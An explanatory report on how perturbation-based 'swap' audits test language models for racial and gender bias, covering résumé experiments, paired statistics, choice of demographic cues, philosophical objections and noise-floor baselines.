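# Limits of perturbation-based bias audits for conversational and agentic AI systems

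## How a swap audit works and what it can answer

A bias audit tests whether a system that makes or guides decisions treats people differently because of something that ought not to matter, such as their race or gender. One common kind changes a single detail of an input, often a name, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. Computer scientists call this counterfactual prompting, and social scientists who use it on job applications call it a correspondence audit. This report uses "swap audit" for both. The attribute is the property being tested, such as race, and the cue is the wording that signals it. The distinction matters because an auditor can change only the cue.

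Auditors now run swap audits on large language models, but the method comes from field experiments on people. In the best-known experiment, run in 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They sent most advertisers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé in each pair, chosen at random, carried a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other carried a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago did not readily link to the expected race.

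Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names. The names were randomly assigned, so they caused the gap of 3.2 percentage points. The gap also depended on the quality of the résumé. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan listed several weaknesses of their study, all of which remain when a machine replaces the employer. The study measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the name or read it as a sign of race, and people with racially distinctive names may not represent everyone in their group.

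A swap audit can make a closer comparison when it tests a language model than when it tests an employer. An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would notice, so economists studying hiring had to send different résumés and rely on randomisation to even out the differences. A language model called twice in separate sessions keeps nothing from the first call, so the auditor can submit the same résumé under both names and use each case as its own control.

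### The procedure

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed these steps in a hiring audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They chose race as the main attribute. For each of about 6,000 real US job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They ran each profile separately through 14 models, instructing the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. They set the models to pick the most probable next word every time, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers. They counted a "yes" as a callback and excluded answers containing neither word. This left 24,024 pairs per model, which they used to test whether the two names fared differently.

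That last step is easiest to follow with small invented numbers. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs and sorts them by what happened under each name:

| | Accepted under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted under name A** | 560 | 40 |
| **Rejected under name A** | 20 | 380 |

The decision was the same under both names in 940 pairs and changed in the other 60, so the flip rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The flip rate counts changes in either direction. To see which name did better, the auditor compares acceptance rates. Name A was accepted in 600 of 1,000 pairs (560 + 40), or 60%, and name B in 580 (560 + 20), or 58%, so the signed gap is 2 percentage points in favour of A. The 560 pairs accepted under both names cancel out, so the flipped pairs alone give the same figure, (40 − 20) / 1,000.

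Could a gap of that size be luck? McNemar's test, the standard tool for paired yes-or-no data, looks only at the pairs that flipped. If neither name had an advantage, each of the 60 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected split is 30 to 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. The actual 40 lies 10 above expectation, or roughly 2.6 standard deviations. Squaring that gives the test statistic, which has a shorter formula:

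(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.7

A value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred audits (p ≈ 0.01). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more conservative version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring. It would give about 6.0 here (p ≈ 0.014).

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the pairing. An analyst who ignored it and compared 600 acceptances in 1,000 with 580 in 1,000, as if they came from unrelated applicants, would get p ≈ 0.36 and report no significant difference.

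Even so, 1,000 pairs is a modest sample. With 60 flips, the split has to reach 38 to 22, a gap of 1.6 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. An audit of this size would usually miss a true gap of one point. With 24,024 pairs and a similar flip rate, a gap of about 0.3 points is enough. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Four pairs that share a job posting are not quite independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated their results by resampling whole postings, and their conclusions held.

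Flip rate and signed gap can come apart, as three of their models illustrate:

| Model | Only the White name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Flip rate | Signed gap (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |

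GPT-oss-120b flipped its decision twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B rarely flipped, but when it did, it clearly favored the Black name. An auditor who reports only the signed gap would pass GPT-oss-120b, even though its decision changed with the name for about one candidate in nine. Using only the flip rate would rank it the worst of the three, which might also be wrong because a model can change its answer even when the input stays the same.

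### Matched cases and real applicants

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalizes an intuition similar to the one behind the swap. It defines a decision as fair to a person if the decision would have been the same in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. A swap cannot fully test this, because everything that follows from group membership would also change in that world.

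Kusner and colleagues use the example of car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and that members of one race also tend to drive red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If an auditor changes the race on the form but leaves the car red, the price stays the same and the insurer passes. The insurer fails the standard of Kusner and colleagues, because the same driver, born into another group, might have bought a car of a different colour. Applying that standard requires a causal model of how race affects everything else in the file, which an auditor working from résumés rarely has. Work on language models often uses the term "counterfactual fairness" for the narrower property that the auditor's swap tests. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness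 Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as unchanged output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute.

A swap audit can show that a system treats matched cases unequally, but not that outcomes are unequal among real applicants, who differ in schools, jobs, addresses and phrasing as well as in name.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly independent bias audit of the tools' outcomes. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of each race and sex category that the tool selects by the share in the most selected category. In the rule's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for a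 ratio of 0.84. The data must come from real use of the tool, with test data allowed only where there are too few real records. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that auditors may not infer applicants' demographics and that the law requires no particular action whatever the ratios are. The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

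A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the invented example above, the ratio of acceptance rates is 58 to 60, or 0.97. That is far above 0.8, the level below which the federal "four-fifths" guideline flags a concern, but McNemar's test still detects a difference. Conversely, a name swap must show no difference for a tool that never receives names, however much its acceptance rates differ between groups of real applicants.

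In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) came close to demonstrating this. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district and calculated impact ratios. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, the ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

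*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gaps. It tested nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real candidate–job pairs with personal details masked. The lowest impact ratio across racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a rival product that scored 0.957 on the same test, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. No name swap could have revealed gaps of this kind, but they don't prove unequal treatment. Groups of real applicants may differ in relevant experience, and an impact ratio cannot separate those differences from bias.

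Swap audits fit poorly into the two branches of US discrimination law: disparate treatment, which covers decisions made because of race, and disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking rules that harm one group more without good justification. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) point out in *What's in a Name?* that a name audit measures the effect of names, not of race, and conclude that the gaps it finds may amount to disparate impact.

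### Contradictory verdicts

Early hiring swap audits of the same models disagreed even on the direction of bias, which suggests that a swap audit's result depends on more than the model's bias.

Besides calculating ratios, Gaebler and colleagues ran a swap audit on their teaching applications. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately above men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones. Salinas and colleagues asked models for advice about a named person, such as what starting salary to offer or how much to pay for their used bicycle. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times. White men's names did best overall and Black women's names did worst. Both teams tested versions of GPT-3.5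 and GPT-4.

Another audit from the same period found a third pattern. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job. Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate overall, but ranked last in only three of the five models in the main comparison. The gap between the highest and lowest groups' acceptance rates was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and the order of the groups changed with the prompt's wording and the qualifications it mentioned.

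These results could differ even if no team made a mistake, because the teams posed different tasks, took answers in different formats (a rating in one case and a sum of money in another) and supplied very different amounts of information. Salinas and colleagues found that adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the estimated value of the item for sale, removed the gap in most scenarios. This suggests that names affect the output most when the model has little other information. The teaching applications included a full résumé and an interview transcript. Because the results disagree, a single task cannot support a general verdict such as "this model is biased against Black applicants."

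Newer models give different results from the ones in those audits. Gao and colleagues tested models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap; two of the nine lose significance after a correction for testing so many models. Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between model generations, and suggest that developers' later training caused it. The pattern among the newer models is consistent, but the older generation is represented by a single model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that another version of that model favoured minority candidates on a different task.

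### Memory and tools

All of these audits send one prompt and read one answer, but many systems in use do more. A chatbot with memory carries earlier turns, and sometimes earlier sessions, into each new reply, so an auditor has to match that history as part of the input. Parziale and colleagues include this in their fairness test format, in which the tester records the preceding conversation as a precondition, along with the prompt and the model's settings.

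Cases are harder to match when the model uses tools. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as web searches or file edits, each based on the results of earlier ones. If changing a name leads to a different first search, the two runs then read different pages, and the auditor is no longer comparing matched cases from the second step onward.

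## Choosing the cue: whether one edit changes one attribute

Cases can fail to match even in a single prompt, with no memory or tools. An auditor can change an applicant's race only by changing words, and any two words differ in several ways. Replacing Emily with Lakisha on a résumé changes the race a reader is likely to infer, but it may also change the reader's guesses about the applicant's age and her parents' income. The names also differ in how often they appeared in a language model's training text and in how the software splits them into tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Such an edit is a compound treatment, meaning that it makes several changes at once, and the auditor cannot tell from the outcome alone which of them mattered.

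Racially distinctive names can also suggest age, religion or national origin. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) draws on three published lists of such names. In one, the names for Black women include Bessie, Hattie and Mattie, which suggest someone elderly, while the names for White men include Mordechai, Shmuel and Stavros, which suggest a religion or a national origin. Another list includes Oakleigh and Brynley for White women, names more common among children. An auditor who compared Hattie with Oakleigh would be varying age as well as race.

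Swapping a name also changes the spelling. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested a search model that scores how well a document matches a query. Swapping one name for another in a professional profile changed the score by 11% on average, and replacing the name with an invented string changed it by 14%. A large score change after a name swap may therefore have nothing to do with the group the name suggests. The comparison is rough, because Kong tried only five swaps of each kind, and an invented string also removes a recognisable name. Short letter sequences predicted how individual names moved one part of the score about as well as race and gender labels did, but a name's spelling is correlated with its social associations, so neither result identifies the cause.

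The choice of cue would not matter if every way of signalling an attribute had the same effect. Researchers in causal inference call that assumption treatment variation irrelevance. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on epidemiological methods, explains it as the requirement that an exposure have the same effect on a person however the person came to be exposed. Weight loss does not meet this requirement, because losing ten kilograms through exercise affects health very differently from losing ten through illness.

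For an audit, let P(g, c) be the probability of a favourable answer when cue c signals group g. The assumption requires that, for any two cues c and c′,

P(g, c) = P(g, c′)

If this holds for both groups, the gap P(g, c) − P(h, c) is the same for every cue, so "the effect of race" refers to a single number. Otherwise, the effect can differ from cue to cue.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that auditors cannot assume that one edit to a prompt changes only one attribute, because a model may respond to the wording as well as to the fact it conveys. They take three possible remedies from the causal-inference literature. An auditor can define the edit so narrowly that its possible wordings all have the same effect, vary the wording and show that the result is stable, or accept that different wordings have different effects and estimate an average across them. Yang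 and colleagues choose averaging, and compare the attribute edit with a benign edit, such as a paraphrase, that changes a similar amount of text.

### Four cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether the result is stable. They began with 501 questions in which a user asks whether a symptom needs medical care, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment they have experienced is illegal. They chose questions whose correct answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. Using templates, they expanded these to 14,440 questions and combined them with cues to make 14.8 million prompts. They signalled race in four ways:

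- **Name:** a line in the model's memory gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone. Each of the three lists supplied 50 names for every combination of race and gender.
- **Explicit label:** the memory line described the user directly, for instance as a Black male.
- **Dialogue history:** an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group came before the question.
- **Dialect:** the question itself was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The standard English version served as the White comparison.

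Three models, LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2, answered with "yes", "no" or a dollar figure. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. For each cue and group, this gave a list of shifts, one per question. If two cues for Black users were interchangeable, they would shift answers to the same questions in the same direction, and their lists of shifts would correlate closely.

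| Comparison | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Same group, different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, different sets of dialogue histories | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialogue histories and other cues | 0.7 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different cue types overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

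The way a prompt signalled race affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. But a correlation is unaffected by any shift that is the same for every question, so the 0.98 correlation does not show that bias was absent. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user, the shifts for Black and White users would still correlate perfectly. The 0.99 correlation between name lists also does not show that the lists capture race reliably, because Black and White names correlated at about 0.99 too. Every name prompt contained the same kind of added memory line, and the models' response to that line may account for most of the agreement.

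Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users in each of nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users while another indicated a disadvantage, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Gender cues also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine combinations. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result across cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

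Some of those disagreements were between a gap and no gap, which is less serious than a reversal. The gaps were also small. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue, and no cue in the race tests moved any model more than 8% from parity. The choice of cue can evidently change the direction of a small gap, but nothing in the study suggests that it would reverse a large one.

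The cues gave different results partly because the models often failed to recognize what the cues were meant to signal. The researchers asked each model to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
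| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Name (range across lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialogue history (range across sets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Names generally produced ratios close to parity. An auditor might report this as equal treatment, but the models may not have detected the cue. OLMo2 never classified an AAVE prompt as coming from a Black user, yet its gaps between dialect and standard English were the largest of any model. It seems to have responded to the form of the language without inferring anything about race. An AAVE speaker whose recommended salary is 8% lower is worse off whether the model responded to dialect or to inferred race, but a developer would need to know which caused the gap in order to fix it.

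The cues also changed the text in ways unrelated to race. Dialogue histories made prompts harder to read and several times longer, while AAVE lowered the measured reading level. Reading level predicted the answer in all nine combinations of task and model, and the race the model inferred predicted it in seven. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations were about $1,240 higher when it inferred that the user was Black, and about $240 higher when the cue was supposed to signal that the user was Black.

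### Explicit labels

If models miss the racial cue in names, an auditor might prefer to state the person's race directly. But American writers often mention race when a person is not White and omit it when the person is, so "White president" sounds odd while "Black president" does not. Linguists call this markedness. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that markedness may distort audits built from templates, which are sentences with a blank for the name of a group.

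*The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, in which models classified sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One set of templates put a race before a job title and defined the job, as in a sentence explaining what a White cartoonist does, so the correct answer was "neutral" for every group. On the broadest set of templates, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the race given was "White" than for the average group. Models often treated sentences about African Americans similarly. The result appeared both in models the researchers had trained for the task and in models they only prompted.

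This does not necessarily mean that the models were prejudiced against White people. Kohankhaki and colleagues think it more likely that explicit mentions of Whiteness are rare in training text and that models handle the unusual phrasing badly, but they did not test this hypothesis directly. The problem may also be shrinking. The average spread between groups in this kind of error was 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B but only 2 for the newer Llama-3-8B.

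Adding a version with no label helps show how much of a result comes from mentioning race at all. If "White" and "Black" both lower the score compared with the unlabelled version, mentioning race is probably part of the cause. However, the unlabelled version isn't neutral. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 guessed that nearly all users without a cue were White.

### Separating a name from a gender

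Some edits have parts that an auditor can change one at a time. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *EQUITRIAGE* for triage, in which an emergency department decides who needs care first. They built patient descriptions from real hospital records, added invented first names, and had models assign an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Their main swap changed the stated gender, the pronouns and the first name, but kept the name's racial association the same. For two of the models, they also changed the gender words alone and the name alone, using 9,346 pairs each time.

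In the table, the ratio is the number of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent divided by the number in which the man was rated less urgent. For the name-only swap, where gender stays the same, the ratio measures a looser kind of asymmetry. A ratio of 1 means the flips were balanced.

| What changed | DeepSeek-V3.1 flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1 ratio | Gemini-3-Flash flip rate | Gemini-3-Flash ratio |
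|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

DeepSeek put women at a disadvantage when only the gender words changed, but not when only the name changed. The name-only swap replaced one woman's name with another from the same racial group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, yet it still changed the urgency level in 9.9% of cases. Most of the 12% flip rate in the main audit may therefore have had little to do with gender, and the evidence of bias is in the direction of the flips rather than their frequency.

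Gemini's answers put women at a disadvantage only when the name and gender changed together. Young and Matthews infer that different mechanisms produce a similar bias in the two models. Their evidence for Gemini is weaker, because they ran the tests that changed only the name or only the gender through a different hosting service from the main audit. The different service might explain why changing one flipped more answers than changing both, and why removing both also flipped 18%.

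Even a clean version of this experiment would have limits. The gender-only swap produces patients such as a 59-year-old man called Keisha, whom a model might treat differently because the combination of name and gender is unusual. The experiment also had no condition that changed a woman's name to a man's while keeping the stated gender the same.

### Dialect

Dialect cannot be split up this way because it affects the wording of the whole request. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano translate their questions literally, so that "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". One native speaker checked all 546 translated components for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped content, and corrected two.

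That check gives some assurance that the meaning survived, but the translations are still not the speech of real users. A literal translation keeps the topic, order and level of detail of the original standard English question. AAVE speakers might ask something different, or switch to standard English when they type to a chatbot. One reviewer can judge whether a sentence sounds natural, but not how often people would write it. As Tonneau and colleagues point out, not all Black Americans speak AAVE and not all AAVE speakers are Black.

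When someone else writes the matching version of a real speaker's text, the two can differ in more than dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions by paid online workers. An earlier audit had used these pairs to test whether models associate the dialect with low-status jobs and crime. The workers were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the standard versions more formal. They also often removed swear words that they had been told to keep. A search for common swear words found more of them in the original than in the standard version for over 10% of pairs. A model that judged the original author more harshly could have been reacting to the profanity.

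Harvey and colleagues prefer to generate questions suited to the chatbot under test and then edit them to include features that linguists have documented in each dialect. They found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave lower-quality responses to prompts in several minoritised dialects of English, and that typos made the problem worse. This method controls formality better than the paired tweets do, but it again uses sentences that no customer wrote.

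### Whether anyone can swap race alone

The difficulties so far are practical, and a better cue might reduce them. But some scholars object that no cue could change race or gender in isolation, because of what race and gender are.

They argue against the widespread view that discrimination is a matter of cause and effect. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many researchers regard audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a court ruling that Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causal inference, uses to support the causal view. Under the ruling, the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

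Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that "everything else" can stay the same. Their example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. Pearl treats sex as a cause of the choice of department and, separately, as a possible direct cause of the admission decision. The objection to this approach has five steps:

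1. Asking what would have happened if only an applicant's sex had been different treats sex as one feature and things like choice of department as its effects.
2. This requires modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay as they are. Sex has to remain the same thing even if its usual effects change.
3. Many of these supposed effects are really part of what sex is as a social category. The roles and expectations that go with being a woman help to define the category.
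4. Changing sex while holding all of this fixed therefore changes only a physical trait, without its social meaning.
5. Discrimination is a distinctive wrong because it acts on that social meaning, so the comparison removes the very thing that it was supposed to detect.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made a similar case about race. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. She argues that recognising discrimination requires a theory of what racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair, given those categories.

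The argument depends mostly on step 3. Someone who thinks that women would still be women in a society where they applied to the same departments as men will reject that step, at least for choice of department. Accepting the whole argument would cast doubt on the inference from "the name made a difference" to "this is racial discrimination", and even more on the inference from "the name made no difference" to "there is no racial discrimination". It would not overturn the findings of résumé experiments, since the names did change the callbacks.

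Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, which a name on a form can change, instead of trying to change race itself. This makes the experiment well defined, but it does not measure the full effect of race on a person's life, including the effect on the schools and jobs that shaped the résumé.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceived race is no easier to isolate than race itself. Suppose a prosecutor who perceives a suspect as Black also forms beliefs about the suspect's income. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a study that holds income fixed removes some of the effect it was designed to measure. If they are separate, the researcher needs evidence that people perceive race without them. A researcher might also exclude income because treating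 people differently on that basis seems fair, but that is a moral judgment, and the researcher should defend it as one.

Language models add a further problem, because nobody can observe what they perceive about a user. Asking a model to guess a user's race, as Tonneau and colleagues did, shows what it infers when asked, but it may not rely on the same inference when it gives advice.

Sen and Wasow (2016) replied differently, by treating race as a bundle of components, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which an experimenter can change. This fits the evidence from language models well, because different cues had different effects. On this view, an audit of names does not measure the effect of race, and adding up the effects of the components may not recover it, since the components can interact. Gemini's triage results would be an example of such an interaction if they hold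 up. Changing only the gender words or only the name did not produce the disadvantage for women that appeared when both changed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state what they take race to be and what they consider fair, but they do not claim that such testing is impossible. An auditor can meet much of their demand by listing what the audit holds fixed and explaining why the remaining difference should not affect the answer.

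### When the answer should change

Sometimes a patient's sex should affect the answer. Young and Matthews left 22 patient descriptions out of their swaps because they involved pregnancy or organs that only one sex has. Abdominal pain is a harder case. In a woman of childbearing age it can be a sign of ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that a man cannot have, which is some reason to rate her as more urgent. But when swapping the sex changed DeepSeek's rating of an abdominal-pain case, it rated the woman less urgent 2.4 times as often as the man. The risk of ectopic pregnancy cannot justify a difference in that direction.

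A statistical test cannot decide which differences are legitimate. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures whether a model is sensitive to an attribute, not whether it should be. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct response, following a policy they developed with domain experts. They then trained models to respond consistently only on pairs where the difference should not matter, and checked that the models still adapted their responses on the other pairs.

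Two answers are consistent if they share their conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, even if details of wording such as pronouns differ. Judging this usually takes another model, which can add its own bias. The scoring model that Demir and colleagues used gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White or male user. They therefore scored both answers under the same prompt, after changing any words in the answers that referred to the user's race or gender.

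An auditor should label the pairs before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to find a medical or legal justification for whatever gap turns up.

### What an auditor can do about it

Since no cue isolates an attribute, it is best to use several. Tonneau and colleagues recommend choosing cues that real users give and reporting each cue's result and the range across cues, instead of a single average. The right cues depend on the system. A résumé screener receives names and sometimes college affiliations, while a chatbot is more likely to receive dialect and earlier conversation, which is harder to match.

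Each group also needs several names, because names within a group differ from one another. Suppose that acceptance rates for individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With k names per group, the gap between two groups then has a standard error of at least

2 × √(2/k) points

if the conclusion is meant to apply to other names as well. Running more résumés cannot reduce it below this level. Four names per group give a standard error of 1.4 points, too large to detect a typical gap of 2 points. Fifty names bring it down to 0.4.

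The auditor can check whether a cue works by asking the model, in a separate session, which group it suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan did the equivalent with people and dropped names that the public did not link to the expected race. If the model does not link the cue to the intended group, the absence of a gap is little evidence of how it treats people whose race it can identify, and the most likely cause of any gap is spelling, reading level or some other property of the text.

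An audit's conclusion should name the cue it tested. A name audit can support the claim "This model accepted fewer résumés with these 50 names." To claim "This model disadvantages Black applicants," auditors need consistent results across cues that Black applicants actually use. They cannot conclude "this model treats Black and White users alike" from names alone when nobody has tested dialect.

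## Separating the effect of the cue from the model's own instability

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b changed its decision on about one candidate in nine when the name changed, with no clear lean towards either group. The names may have influenced decisions in both directions, or the model might have changed just as many decisions after reading the same profile twice or after a trivial rewording. A flip rate alone cannot separate these explanations, so an audit also needs to rerun the identical input, which gives the noise floor, and to test a benign edit, such as a paraphrase, that changes about as much text as the swap.

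### Rerunning the identical input

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of a clinical agent that works through a patient's case in stages, from triage to paperwork. They wrote 16 synthetic cases and ran each one ten times without changing a word. Every run produced six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. For each decision in each case, the ten runs give 45 pairs to compare. If a decision comes out "yes" seven times and "no" three times, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. Across all cases and decisions, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, or 8.7%.

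The rates behind that average ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so part of the second figure may reflect a vague question. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way all ten times, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. A floor therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the auditor includes. An earlier attempt with only four cases gave 13.6%.

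Other models had floors between 2.5% and 23.7% on the same 16 cases, and neither size nor vendor predicted which models would be steadier. An auditor cannot reuse a floor measured on another model, another task or even another decision in the same task.

Most of this noise comes from deliberate randomness in how a model picks each word. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped giving different answers to the same input, and the fourth model's rate of inconsistent answers fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. A model they accessed through a commercial service was still inconsistent 2.3% of the time. Tiny rounding differences can change an answer, and on a shared server these depend on which other requests the machine is processing.

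Gao and colleagues used the same setting, so many of GPT-oss-120b's flips were probably responses to the changed text, though not necessarily to race.

Temperature zero is the wrong choice for an audit if the deployed system uses a higher setting. If a name lowers the chance of acceptance from 51% to 49%, the acceptance rate at temperature zero would fall from 100% to 0%. A far more serious drop, from 90% to 60%, would not show up. Taking a majority vote over several runs has a similar drawback, because it tests a system that votes instead of the deployed one. Voting also removes less noise than one might expect. A vote over five runs cut the clinical agent's floor by 39% (95% confidence interval: 18% to 64%).

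### Comparing the swap with a benign edit

Rerunning the same input doesn't measure how the model reacts to new wording, and every swap changes the wording as well as the attribute. Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters with 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped the gender words in each question. Separately, they had another model paraphrase one sentence, changing the same share of the text as the gender swap did.

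| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Without the paraphrase for comparison, an auditor would have reported that gender changes the smaller model's answer to one question in seven. The comparison leaves no good evidence that gender matters more than any other small edit, though it does not show that the two effects are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess of the gender swap over the paraphrase could be as large as three points. In the larger model, the swap flipped slightly more answers than the paraphrase, and the difference was statistically significant.

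The benign edit must change about as much text as the swap. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a patient description, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. Using a heavy paraphrase as the baseline would make almost any name swap look harmless, and using a very light one would make a long edit look significant.

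Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. The MedPerturb paper had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues tried four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and adding exclamations and other colourful language. They compared each edit with the paraphrase on three questions, two models and five measures of change, for 120 tests in total. After correction for the number of tests, neither gender edit differed significantly from the paraphrase. The only five significant results were for colourful language on the smaller model.

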